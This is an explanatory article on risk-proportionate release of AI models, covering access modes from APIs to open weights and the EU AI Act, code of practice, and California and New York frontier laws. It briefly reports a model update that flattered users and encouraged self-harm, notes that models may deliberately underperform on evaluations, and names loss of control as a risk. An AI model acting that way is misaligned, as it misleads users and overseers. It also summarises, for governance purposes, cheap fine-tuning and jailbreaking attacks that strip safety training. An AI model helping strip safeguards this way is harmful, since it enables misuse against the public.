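# Risk-proportionate release of AI models through open weights, APIs and restricted access

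## What a release decision is and how access modes differ

Releasing an AI model means making it available for other people to use, study, alter or build into products. The organisation that trained it, the developer, decides whether to release it, to whom and in what form. The developer can keep the model for its own staff, open it to a few partners, put it behind a public chat page, sell access over a network, or publish the weights, which are the numbers learned in training that determine the model's behaviour. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and change it. Risk-proportionate release is the principle that developers should give broad access to models that could do little harm and set tighter conditions for models that could do great harm. In law, "proportionate" also means that restrictions must be no heavier than their aim requires.

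Public debate about release has mostly contrasted "open" models with "closed" ones. *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* (Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson, 2024) proposes a more detailed description with three parts. Model aspects are the things a developer could share, such as weights, code, training data or outputs. Access styles are the things a recipient may do with an aspect: sample from the model (send prompts and read answers), inspect it, fine-tune it on new examples, or modify it outright. Access groups are the recipients, including the company's own staff, government testers, outside auditors, researchers and the general public. A release decision determines which groups get which styles of access to which aspects. Different groups can have different access to the same model. For example, the public may get a chat page while a government institute tests the model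 with its filters switched off.

Below, "access mode" means a common pairing of aspect and style, such as prompts and answers over a network or a full copy of the weights.

### The modes and the controls each one leaves

A developer that runs a model on its own servers keeps four main kinds of control after release. It can filter risky text by placing a classifier, a separate model that flags such text, between the user and the model. It can log who asks for what. It can patch the model or its safeguards for every user at once. It can also revoke access by closing an account or shutting the model down. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) gives a similar list of controls and points out that a developer loses all of them for any copy that someone has downloaded.

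| Access mode | What the user can do | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | Outsiders can do nothing; staff use the model as the company allows | Filter, log, patch, revoke |
| Vetted users | Whatever the agreement permits, from prompting to holding a copy | All four if the developer hosts the model; over a downloaded copy, only enforce the contract |
| Chat interface | Type prompts and read answers | Filter, log, patch, revoke |
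| API (a connection through which software sends requests) | Automate requests and build products on the model | All four, with limits on each account's volume |
| Fine-tuning API | Train a hosted version of the model on chosen examples, then query it | All four, and screen the training examples |
| Downloadable weights | Run, inspect, alter, combine and pass on the model | Publish a newer version and ask hosting sites to remove the old one |

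A model kept for internal use stays private only while the company keeps its weights secure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review whose first author is the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, warns that someone who stole a closed model's weights could do anything that people can do with openly released weights, and that closed models are on average more capable. As of December 2025 nobody had publicly confirmed such a theft, although research suggests that AI data centres may not withstand the best-resourced attackers.

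Developers can give vetted users access in two ways. They can host the model and add a check on identity and purpose to all the usual controls, or they can send out the weights, which leaves vetting as nearly the only control. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends downloads for credentialed researchers when a model exceeds a safety threshold but has clear scientific value. In the best-known precedent, Meta offered its LLaMA model to researchers case by case in February 2023, and the weights leaked online one week after it began taking requests (Brammer, 2023, *How Does Access Impact Risk?*). A vetted download stays restricted only while every recipient keeps the file private, so it gives the developer a level of control closer to that of open weights than to that of an API.

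Engineers have looked for access modes between open weights and APIs, but the two described here are not yet practical for frontier models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reviews split deployment, in which part of the model runs on the user's device and the rest on the developer's server. This is slow because the two parts must keep exchanging data, and attackers can easily reconstruct the hidden part when it is small. Another idea is to distribute an encrypted model that works only on inputs the developer has encrypted, but current methods can handle only models with tens of millions of parameters, far fewer than a leading language model has.

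A chat interface and an API give the developer the same controls but serve different people. Chat needs no technical skill. An API lets a programmer send thousands of requests and put the model inside other software, so both useful work and abuse can grow quickly. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) notes that a developer can authenticate API users, cap their volume and block them at any time. It also lists drawbacks: thieves can steal access keys, customers must trust the developer with sensitive data, and the developer can change the model without notice, which makes it harder to build on or study.

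Fine-tuning access starts to blur the boundary between closed and open models. The customer uploads examples, the developer trains a version of the model on them using its own machines, and the customer then queries the result. This training can make the model less likely to refuse harmful requests. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites an attack that compromised safety training with as few as ten hostile examples, for under $0.20 through OpenAI's API. The attack worked on both the closed GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's downloadable Llama 2. The paper concludes that restricting downloads does not fix the underlying weakness.

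That objection is right about the weakness but leaves out what a provider can do afterwards. Toh and Jain reply that a provider can detect and revoke a harmful fine-tune on its own servers, whereas nobody can do either with a copy on someone else's machine. This somewhat overstates how well providers can detect harmful fine-tunes, since Casper and colleagues list reliable detection of disguised training data among the unsolved problems of fine-tuning APIs, but providers can revoke the ones they find. Toh and Jain also suggest that a developer planning to publish weights can first offer fine-tuning with few restrictions and watch what people try to do with it.

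Downloadable weights give users the most freedom. People can run the model on their own machines without sending private data to anyone, adapt it to languages that large companies neglect, and study its internals. The release of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, made independent safety research on a near-frontier system possible. Most such models are open-weight rather than open source, because the developer withholds the training data and code. Users can also delete any filter that came with the model and train it to stop refusing requests. Toh and Jain cite researchers who undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing. Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so tamper resistance can at best make this laborious.

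### Nobody can recall published weights

Two OpenAI releases from 2025 show the difference between hosting a model and releasing its weights. In April the company updated GPT-4o, a model it hosts. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI then restored the previous version. Casper and colleagues observe that no comparable step exists for gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open-weight model, which has more than three million downloads a month from the hosting site Hugging Face. OpenAI could stop distributing the file, but people who had already downloaded it would keep their copies.

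A developer can only partly undo the release of model weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that removing a model from hosting sites puts a significant barrier in front of casual wrongdoers, though a motivated person can find a copy that someone else has stored. A developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it. Licence terms are even less effective. *Beyond the Binary* points to the alleged military use of Meta's open models despite an explicit ban in the licence. The EU AI Act's definitions, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, distinguish "withdrawal" of an AI system, which means preventing its further supply, from "recall", which means getting it back or disabling it where it is already in use. Developers can withdraw published weights to some extent, but they cannot recall them.

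Because an open-weight release is permanent, testing beforehand also provides less assurance. An evaluation covers a model only as it was when tested. Other people later fine-tune the model, merge it with others and connect it to tools, and Toh and Jain stress that a passing result for the original does not carry over to these modified versions. Techniques for getting more out of existing models also keep improving, so a model may become more dangerous after release without any action by its developer. The developer learns less than it would from a hosted model, because it cannot see who uses the weights or for what. Staged release, in which a developer widens access gradually and runs checks before each stage, can reduce these problems, but only if the checks happen before the weights are available to download.

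### Why the order is not a scale of danger

Risk may not rise evenly across the access modes, which run from internal use to downloadable weights. Brammer, writing for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, rated six categories of risk at seven levels of access. Brammer concluded that the risks of malicious use, breaches of rules, unforeseen capabilities and the loss of human oversight all increase with access, but that the risk of reinforcing social bias goes up and down. The ratings rested partly on the judgement of a working group, because little data existed. Kembery and colleagues object to calling access a "spectrum". They argue that the word suggests each step adds a similar amount of usefulness or danger in every field, and that nobody has shown this to be true.

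People may be unable to use a released model because they lack the money or skill. Solaiman and colleagues separate availability, whether a developer has released something, from accessibility, whether a given person can use it. They describe three axes of accessibility. Resourcing is the hardware and money a user needs. Technical usability is the skill needed, which a good interface can almost eliminate. Utility is what the user gets from the model once it runs, which depends on factors such as the languages it handles and how much text it accepts.

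Solaiman and colleagues' figures for early 2025 show how expensive it can be to run a model whose weights are free. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta gives away, needs at least eight Nvidia H100 processors at about $25,000 each, even when compressed to half its original numerical precision. At full precision and with the longest inputs, it needs twelve, which cost $300,000 before servers and electricity. DeepSeek v3 needs $256,000 of processors. Few individuals can use such a download directly, but anyone with a phone can use a free chat page, including people with bad intentions and no technical ability. Solaiman and colleagues mention apps with simple interfaces to image models, which people, some of them minors, have used to make sexual images of others without consent.

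So a chat product can put more people within reach of a given harm than a set of published weights does. For large models, that should not reassure a developer much, because users don't need to own the hardware. Other companies host open models and sell access by the request. In the same comparison, third parties offered Llama 3.1 405B at $5 per million input tokens (fragments of words), half the price of GPT-4. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) likewise treats cheap hosting as an answer to the worry that open models are too demanding for most researchers. Hosting makes filters and logs possible again, but the hosting company controls them instead of the developer.

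Hardware needs are falling as well. *React-ing to Grace Hopper 200* (2026), a test of five open coding models, divides the field as of April 2026 into two groups. Large models need at least 400 GB of memory, on machines that rent for about $30 an hour, while efficient models run on high-end desktop computers. One of the efficient models, MiniMax M2.5, has the same reported score on a standard software-repair benchmark as the larger Kimi K2.5 and needs hardware that costs half as much. A well-funded criminal group could have paid the 2025 prices anyway. Weights stay public after release while computing gets cheaper, so a developer that relies on cost to limit misuse will have less protection over time.

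The order of access modes roughly ranks the developer's ability to intervene after release. That ability drops sharply when the developer gives others the weights, and much less between hosted modes. The danger of a particular release also depends on what the model can do, who can afford to use it and how much skill the harm requires.

### Risk, and the part that safeguards leave behind

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines risk as "the combination of the probability and severity of a harm", and the EU AI Act's definition is almost identical. Access mode mainly affects probability, by changing how many people can attempt a harm, how likely a safeguard is to stop them, and how long they can keep trying. It can also affect severity, because a developer that spots abuse in its logs may stop it early.

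The AI Risk Management Framework of NIST, the US standards institute, describes residual risk as the risk remaining after risk treatment, that is, once safeguards are in place. *Acceptable Misalignment* (2026) adopts this term and notes that Article 9(5) of the EU AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" AI systems, a legal category defined by use, to ensure that residual risk is judged acceptable.

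The same model has a different residual risk in each access mode. Suppose a model knows enough chemistry to help a poisoner, and a classifier catches most of the relevant requests. If the developer offers the model through an API, the residual risk comes from requests that get past the classifier before the developer notices and closes the account. If the developer publishes the weights, users can run the model without the classifier, so only safeguards that survive tampering reduce the risk. A measurement of residual risk taken with the developer's filters on therefore doesn't describe the risk of publishing the weights. Some developers instead assess marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what existing models and tools already allow, but this also depends on the access mode.

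### Two claims from 2024

In the EU AI Act, a "deployer" is an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority, such as a bank that runs a customer-service chatbot. The company that develops a model and places it on the market is the "provider". Kembery and colleagues, like some others who write on AI governance, use "deployer" for the company that releases the model. Below, "deployer" has only its EU meaning, and "developer" means the organisation that trains a model and decides on its release.

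With that translation, the paper makes two claims about the rules as they stood in December 2024. The first is that significant legislation already accepts the need for release in proportion to risk. The support for this claim is thin, because the paper cites only a page about responsible scaling policies, which are companies' own safety commitments and not law. The page is by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

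The paper's second claim is that developers have no clear guidance on how to handle different access modes. It reports finding no major legislation that explicitly distinguished between modes, and singles out Article 51 of the EU AI Act, which defines general-purpose models with "systemic risk" without considering how the form of access contributes to that risk. The safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI contained no explicit criteria for which groups should get which kind of access, although Anthropic had named a tiered access system as a priority. The laws and releases of the two years since then test both claims.

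## The EU AI Act and its code of practice

Kembery and colleagues complained in 2024 that no major law distinguished between access modes, and they singled out the EU's AI Act. The EU has since filled in much of the detail. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties for developers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025. A few weeks earlier, independent experts had finished a code of practice on how to meet those duties. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, enforces the duties through its AI Office.

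### Duties for every general-purpose model

A general-purpose AI model is one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks, as large language models do. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on the model rules, a model normally counts as general-purpose if it can generate text, speech, images or video and its training took more than 10²³ floating point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps in a computation.

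The duties begin when the provider places the model on the EU market, which means first making it available there, whether through an API, a download, a cloud service or an app built on the model. A developer that keeps a model in-house can also have duties if its use of the model is essential to a service it sells or affects people's rights. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), an earlier set of questions and answers, adds that the exception for purely internal use does not cover models with systemic risk, the legal category for the most capable models. For those models, the choice of access mode therefore rarely decides whether the developer has duties.

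Article 53 gives model providers four duties, and the European Commission's *Article 53* page has their current wording. A provider must write technical documentation on training, testing and evaluation results, which the authorities can request. It must give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits. It must adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. A provider based outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it.

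Developers who release a model as open source are exempt from the two documentation duties and from appointing a representative. To qualify, they must publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model. According to PPC Land's trade-press report *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, developers lose the exemption if they charge for commercial use, or if they collect personal data in return for access, unless they collect it only for security.

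The open-source exemption ends once a model has systemic risk. The European Commission justifies the exemption by the research that open models support and the transparency they offer. That argument works for documentation, because anyone can inspect published weights, but publishing a model does not test it for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help build a weapon. The developer of an open-source model with systemic risk must therefore produce all the documentation and meet every extra duty that applies to such models.

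### Which models have systemic risk

The Act defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to the most capable general-purpose models and could significantly affect the EU market, either through a model's reach or through harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. The effect must also be able to spread widely through products built on the model. Under the July 2026 consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model qualifies as having systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

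A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the threshold or of learning that it will, which may be before training ends. Under the procedure on the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the provider can argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. If the Commission rejects the argument, the duties apply. If the Commission has designated a model as posing systemic risk, the provider can give new reasons and ask for a reassessment after six months. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk.

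The Commission uses seven criteria in Annex XIII to decide which models to designate. The first four, listed on Prighter's *Annex XIII* page, are the number of parameters, the quality or size of the dataset, the training compute, and the types of input and output. The other three, listed in a copy of the Act kept by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, are benchmark results (including the model's autonomy and its access to tools), reach in the EU market, and the number of registered end-users. The law presumes high reach once the model is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

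Training compute is a crude proxy for capability. The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter wrote that they had assumed it would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers. Soder and Prović (2025), in *From Code to Compliance*, estimated that about 33 models were above the threshold in July 2025. The two figures are not directly comparable, since one provider can have several models, but the drafters also cited estimates of hundreds of models within a few years. The threshold was still 10²⁵ in July 2026. A developer can therefore cross it with an open model that is well behind the frontier, and can then recover the open-source exemption only by arguing successfully under Article 52.

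### What the provider does before and after release

Article 55 adds four duties for providers of models with systemic risk, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* page. They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks from its development, release and use, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against attack. The article does not set a timetable for the evaluations or define acceptable risk, but the code of practice supplies a timetable and a method for deciding which risks are acceptable.

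The code is voluntary, and providers may show compliance by other means, which the Commission then assesses. The drafters caution that following the code is not "conclusive evidence of compliance", in text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*. Soder and Prović expected most companies to sign anyway, because other routes might attract closer scrutiny. Meta declined to sign in 2025, as PPC Land reported. By mid-2026 most of the relevant providers had signed, according to the European Commission.

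Release decisions fall under the code's Safety and Security chapter, which applies only to models with systemic risk. Its text is on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page. Together with Article 52, it produces this timetable:

| When | What the provider does | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Within two weeks of reaching the compute threshold, or of knowing that the model will reach it | Notifies the Commission | Article 52 |
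| Within four weeks of notifying, and at least two weeks before the model goes on the market | Approves a safety framework with its criteria for acceptable risk | Measure 1.1 |
| Before the model goes on the market | Completes a full risk assessment and decides whether to proceed | Measures 1.2 and 4.2 |
| By the day the model goes on the market | Gives the AI Office a report justifying the decision; may take 15 more business days if it sends an interim report | Measure 7.7 |
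| At least every six months, for its most capable models | Updates the report, with some exceptions | Measure 7.6 |
| After learning that the model was involved in a serious incident | Reports within 2 days for disrupted critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm | Measure 9.3 |

Before release, a provider must normally have the model assessed by independent evaluators as well as its own staff. It can go without the independent evaluators if it searched early and found nobody qualified, or if the model is no riskier than one that has already been through the process. After release, the provider must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards.

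The provider must also keep monitoring for misuse, and the methods available depend on how the model is released. The code suggests logging the model's inputs and outputs, which only whoever hosts the model can do. A developer that has published its weights can still use other methods the code suggests, such as monitoring software repositories, known malware and public forums.

### Risk tiers, safety margins and the decision to proceed

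Signatories of the code must decide in advance how they will judge whether a risk is acceptable. Every signatory considers four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; loss of human control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and large-scale manipulation of people. It adds any others its analysis identifies. For each of the four, it defines measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one that its model has not reached. It also describes the safeguards it would need at each tier and explains why its use of the tiers keeps the risk acceptable.

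The judgement must include a safety margin. Suppose a developer's third cyber tier begins where a model can break into well-defended networks unaided, and tests place a new model just below it. The developer can't simply record a pass, because its testers may have failed to draw out the model's full ability, that ability may improve after the assessment, and users may get round the safeguards. The code lists these reasons for a margin but requires only that its size be "appropriate". Since each developer also writes its own tiers, the code constrains it mostly by making it commit to criteria beforehand and defend them to the AI Office.

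If the risk is not acceptable, or the developer can foresee that it soon won't be, the developer may not proceed until it has dealt with the risk. Under Measure 4.2 it must, as necessary, keep the model off the market, restrict it (for instance through licence terms or limits on use), withdraw it or recall it. It then adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. The same rule covers further development of the model and the developer's own use of it.

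Nobody can recall published weights, so a developer planning an open-weight release has to get this decision right before publication, with a margin wide enough for whatever people may later do to the model. The code's reasons for having a margin apply more strongly to open weights, although it does not state that they need a wider one.

### Proportionality and release strategy in the code

Signatories accept in the chapter's third recital, an introductory statement of principle, that how they assess and mitigate systemic risks "should be proportionate to the risks". This applies to the degree of scrutiny, particularly "the level of detail in documentation and reporting". A developer with a riskier model must therefore produce more evidence, but the recital does not require narrower access to that model.

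Under Measure 5.1 of the code, safeguards must withstand attacks such as fine-tuning and jailbreaking (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training), "taking into account the model's release and distribution strategy". Examples of safeguards include limiting an API to vetted users, widening access gradually as monitoring results come in, and "not making the model parameters publicly available for download initially". An appendix lists "release and distribution strategies" among the sources of systemic risk, along with how easily attackers can remove a model's safeguards and how many people use the model.

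A model whose safeguards are refusal training and a filter on the server can therefore meet Measure 5.1 when released through an API but not when released as a download. Its capability tier stays the same, but the estimated risk and the strength of the safeguards change. In its report to the AI Office, the developer must compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk when testers have drawn out the model's full abilities. A developer considering open weights should rely most on the estimate that doesn't depend on its own servers.

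Parts of the chapter resemble an assessment of marginal risk. A developer need not meet the code's security commitment, which guards against theft of the weights, if a more capable model is already free to download. Its duties are also lighter for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. To qualify, the new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and must not introduce a materially different risk scenario. Because benchmark scores don't depend on how a model is released, a developer could try to claim the lighter duties for a planned open-weight model by comparing it with its own hosted model. The requirement about risk scenarios should rule this out, because a copy stripped of its safeguards that no one can switch off is a new scenario, but the code does not address this case.

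The code is also unclear about developers that open a model in stages. Legally, a developer places a model on the market only once, when the model first becomes available. If a company launches a model through an API in March and publishes its weights in September, the full assessment and report were due in March. The company must still update both when it has grounds to think its earlier justification no longer holds. A justification that relied on server-side filters, for example, wouldn't hold for published weights. However, the code sets an explicit deadline before release only for updates that follow from "a deliberate change to a model", and a lawyer could argue that publishing unchanged weights is not one. The developer can remove this doubt in its first report, which must list the foreseeable conditions that would undermine its justification and so should include publication of the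 weights.

### What proportionality means in law, and whom it binds

EU law uses proportionality to test the actions of public authorities. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to the evaluations that regulators may require of AI companies. Several of the researchers work at the AI Office but wrote in a personal capacity. A measure is suitable if it serves a legitimate aim and achieves a minimum level of effectiveness. It is necessary if no less restrictive measure would be equally effective. It is balanced if its burden does not clearly outweigh its benefit.

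The proportionality test applies to the regulator, so if the AI Office requires a provider to run an evaluation or restrict a model, that requirement must be proportionate. A developer that chooses to keep a model behind an API, or to turn down an applicant for access, doesn't have to pass the test. In governance papers, "risk-proportionate release" is advice to developers about how much access to give, so a developer that follows it can be far more cautious than the law could force it to be.

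Mougan and colleagues turn the legal test into a comparison of evaluations. Each evaluation has a burden, which includes money, staff time, computing and intrusion into the provider's business. It also has an effectiveness, which is the information it yields about a particular risk. If b(e) is the burden of evaluation e and v(e) its effectiveness, the test looks like this:

- e is suitable if v(e) reaches some minimum value;
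- e is necessary if no other evaluation is at least as effective and less burdensome, that is, if there is no f with v(f) ≥ v(e) and b(f) < b(e);
- e is balanced if b(e) is not clearly excessive for the v(e) it delivers.

The evaluations that pass the necessity test form a Pareto frontier, meaning the regulator can get more information only by imposing more burden. Balancing means choosing among these evaluations.

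In practice, nobody has a single number for v(e). Mougan and colleagues propose judging whether an evaluation is realistic, sensitive enough to detect progress, specific to the risk, and rigorous as a measurement. One evaluation may be more realistic than another but less rigorous, and someone then has to judge whether the difference matters for the model being evaluated.

A suitable evaluation has to reflect the conditions under which people will use the model, including how they access it. When no risk estimate exists yet, open-source availability can serve as an early indicator of how much testing to require. The release and distribution strategy also counts when the regulator weighs the burden on the provider, although Mougan and colleagues don't explain in which direction it counts.

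### Three cyber evaluations compared

Their worked example is a criminal who uses an AI model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. Three existing evaluations test this ability by giving a model such tasks in a controlled environment.

| Evaluation | What the model faces | What the result reveals | Burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| HonestCyberEval | Code with planted flaws, with the relevant segments pointed out | Failure suggests low risk; success is only a weak sign of danger | Low: self-contained and cheap to run |
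| BountyBench | A wider range of tasks from across an attack, in conditions closer to an expert's work | Gradual differences in ability, and the ways in which the model fails | Higher: several systems to set up and more computing |
| CyberGym | A larger and more varied set of flaws to find and exploit from start to finish | The most precise and statistically reliable picture | Apparently the highest |

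All three are arguably suitable. They leave out other kinds of attack, such as code-breaking, but each is specific and realistic enough for this scenario.

Each evaluation can also be necessary, depending on the level of effectiveness a regulator wants. HonestCyberEval is the cheapest way to get a rough screening, and CyberGym is needed for the greatest confidence. But it would be unnecessary to require a CyberGym run that cost more than BountyBench and had too few tasks to give more information.

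Mougan and colleagues suggest that a regulator could start with the cheapest evaluation. If a model clearly fails to exploit a flaw even after being shown where to look, it is unlikely to succeed in the real world, and testing can stop. If it succeeds, or if there are other signs of higher risk, the regulator can require BountyBench and then perhaps CyberGym. The precautionary principle, which also binds EU authorities, supports further testing until the regulator is confident enough in the risk estimate.

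Stopping early is safe only if the model failed because it lacks the capability being tested. A model may also fail because its testers prompted it badly or because it deliberately underperformed, and the code requires developers to guard against both. The stepwise method also saves the least effort for the most capable models. A leading model of late 2026 would probably pass a simplified screening, so its developer should expect to run the more expensive tests. If the developer planned to publish the weights, a suitable evaluation would also have to cover versions an attacker could create by fine-tuning, as OpenAI tried to do for gpt-oss.

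Mougan and colleagues do not quantify burden or information, and they describe weighing one against the other as an open research problem. A regulator can use their method to rule out wasteful demands, but not yet to calculate how much computing time a given gain in confidence is worth.

### How far the 2024 objection still holds

Kembery and colleagues were right that Article 51 does not mention how people get access to the model, in either the original or the July 2026 text. However, the reach and user numbers in Annex XIII depend partly on how the model is released. A recital in the copy published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya also states that thresholds for systemic risk "could take into account the way the model will be placed on the market". The Commission may therefore include the mode of access in the classification, but the compute threshold still does not depend on it.

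The user counts in Annex XIII also work better for hosted models than for open weights. API customers have accounts, but people who download weights from a public site, or copy them from someone else, may never register with the developer. A model that thousands of companies run on their own machines could therefore appear to have few users, although the Commission could still designate it based on its capabilities.

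The open-source exemption in Article 53 depends on whether a model's weights are public, so the broader claim that no major law distinguished between access modes was too strong even in 2024. The exemption gives lighter duties to developers that give up most of their control, which people worried about misuse may find odd. This seems defensible below the systemic-risk threshold, because the exemption removes only paperwork and the models it covers are less capable.

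The code, published seven months after the objection, addresses more of it. Signatories now have to consider release strategy when they identify risks and when they choose safeguards. But the code does not match risk tiers to access modes or access groups. A developer whose model reaches a given biological risk tier can't look up whether it may publish the weights or sell API access to everyone, or must admit only vetted laboratories. It has to work that out and justify its decision, so the complaint about missing guidance still holds for the choice of access.

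### When someone who modifies open weights becomes a provider

Anyone can retrain a model with open weights, so the Commission needed a rule for when someone who does so takes on a provider's duties. *EU AI Act unpacked 27*, a summary of the Commission's guidelines by the law firm Freshfields, explains that the modification must significantly change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission assumes such a change when the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. For a model trained with 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold is 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

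If a modifier cannot find out or estimate the original model's training compute, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other general-purpose model. The rule applies only to outsiders. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), another law firm's summary, notes that further training by the original provider never creates a new model, however much compute it takes. An outsider who becomes a provider has duties only for the modification, such as documenting the changes and the new training data.

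The Commission set the threshold high so that most companies that adapt a model would avoid these duties. A company could take a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP and add 3 × 10²⁴ more without becoming a provider. The added compute alone is thirty times the level at which the Commission starts to treat a model as general-purpose. The threshold works poorly for safety because compute is a bad guide to how much a modification changes the risk. Someone could undo a strong model's safety training, as researchers did with Llama 2-Chat, using far less compute than the threshold.

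PPC Land reported that the one-third figure is only an "indicative criterion", so regulators may still have room to pursue a dangerous modification that takes little compute. The European Commission's FAQ, however, mentions no other case in which a modifier becomes a provider. For now, planning for tampering falls to the original developer, which has to test its safeguards against fine-tuning before it publishes the model. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, the developer also remains responsible for the model when another company builds it into a product for the EU, unless the developer has explicitly excluded the EU market. The other company has to meet the separate rules for AI systems.

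### What the Commission can enforce in December 2026

The Commission has had full enforcement powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, obtain access to a model for testing, require safeguards and fine a provider up to 3% of its global annual turnover. It can also require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. During the first year, the AI Office treated signatories as acting in good faith even if they had not yet carried out every commitment, but that grace period is over. Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

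These powers come from the Act. The code and the Commission's guidelines are not directly binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. A provider that breaks a commitment in the code violates the Act if it has not met Articles 53 to 55 by other means. The European Commission describes technical discussions with providers as its "first tool of choice" and intends to use its formal powers if those discussions fall short.

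A regulation in force since 10 August 2026 sets out how the Commission tests models, appoints outside experts and runs proceedings that may lead to a fine (Future of Life Institute, *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*). According to the regulation's preamble on EUR-Lex, the AI Act allows the Commission to request access through an API or by other technical means, including source code. Companies that build on a general-purpose model can report suspected breaches through the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026).

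The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, a briefing by the law firm Steptoe, the regulation gives companies more time to prepare for the rules on high-risk AI systems but does not suspend or defer the duties for general-purpose models.

The Omnibus also adds a ban on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent, and its recitals address access more directly than the model rules do. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (EUR-Lex, 2026) covers systems made for this purpose and systems that foreseeably produce such material because they lack reasonable safeguards. Providers that keep control through a platform or web interface may have to follow up reports of misuse. If users circumvent the safeguards, the provider must take corrective measures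 that are reasonable for the system, "including its release and distribution strategy (such as open-source releases)". A developer that has published its weights would not have to take measures it cannot carry out, but would still need adequate safeguards at the time of release. Those safeguards must withstand foreseeable circumvention "without significant technical modification", a lower standard than the resistance to fine-tuning attacks that the code expects of models with systemic risk.

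## California's and New York's frontier AI laws

California's and New York's laws require developers of the most powerful AI models to write, publish and follow their own rules for managing catastrophic risk, and to publish a report with each new model. Under this disclosure-based regulation, the state checks whether a developer is open and consistent about its decisions, but leaves the decisions to the developer. The EU's code of practice goes further by requiring developers to consider their release strategy when they judge risk.

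Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). New York's counterpart is the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, known as the RAISE Act. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025 and approved an amendment on 27 March 2026 (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026). The amended text follows SB 53 almost word for word in many places.

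### Whom the laws cover

Both laws apply to "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. The count includes any fine-tuning the developer adds later. Anyone who trains such a model is a "frontier developer". Frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year are "large frontier developers" and have heavier duties.

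An open-weight model somewhat behind the frontier can therefore fall under the EU's rules for systemic risk but outside both state laws. According to the preamble to SB 53, as archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), such models may pose catastrophic risks in future and may then need further legislation. On the natural reading, people who fine-tune someone else's open model also fall outside both state laws unless they use more than 10²⁶ operations themselves.

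Both laws focus on "catastrophic risk", which they define as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

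The definition excludes information that is already public in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model. A developer can therefore cite a textbook that contains the same instructions, but not a rival's open-weight model. This makes the baseline narrower than in the usual assessment of marginal risk.

### What developers must publish and report

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended |
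|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large developers publish one and review it yearly | The same, but they must describe "in detail" how they handle each topic |
| Before or at deployment | Every frontier developer publishes a transparency report; large ones add summaries of their risk assessments | The same |
| Internal use | Large developers send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any risk assessment, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they specify | The same, to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which must agree to any other schedule |
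| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days of discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Report within 72 hours of establishing the incident or having reason to believe in it; the same 24-hour rule |
| Registration | None | Large developers file a statement every two years and share the office's costs |
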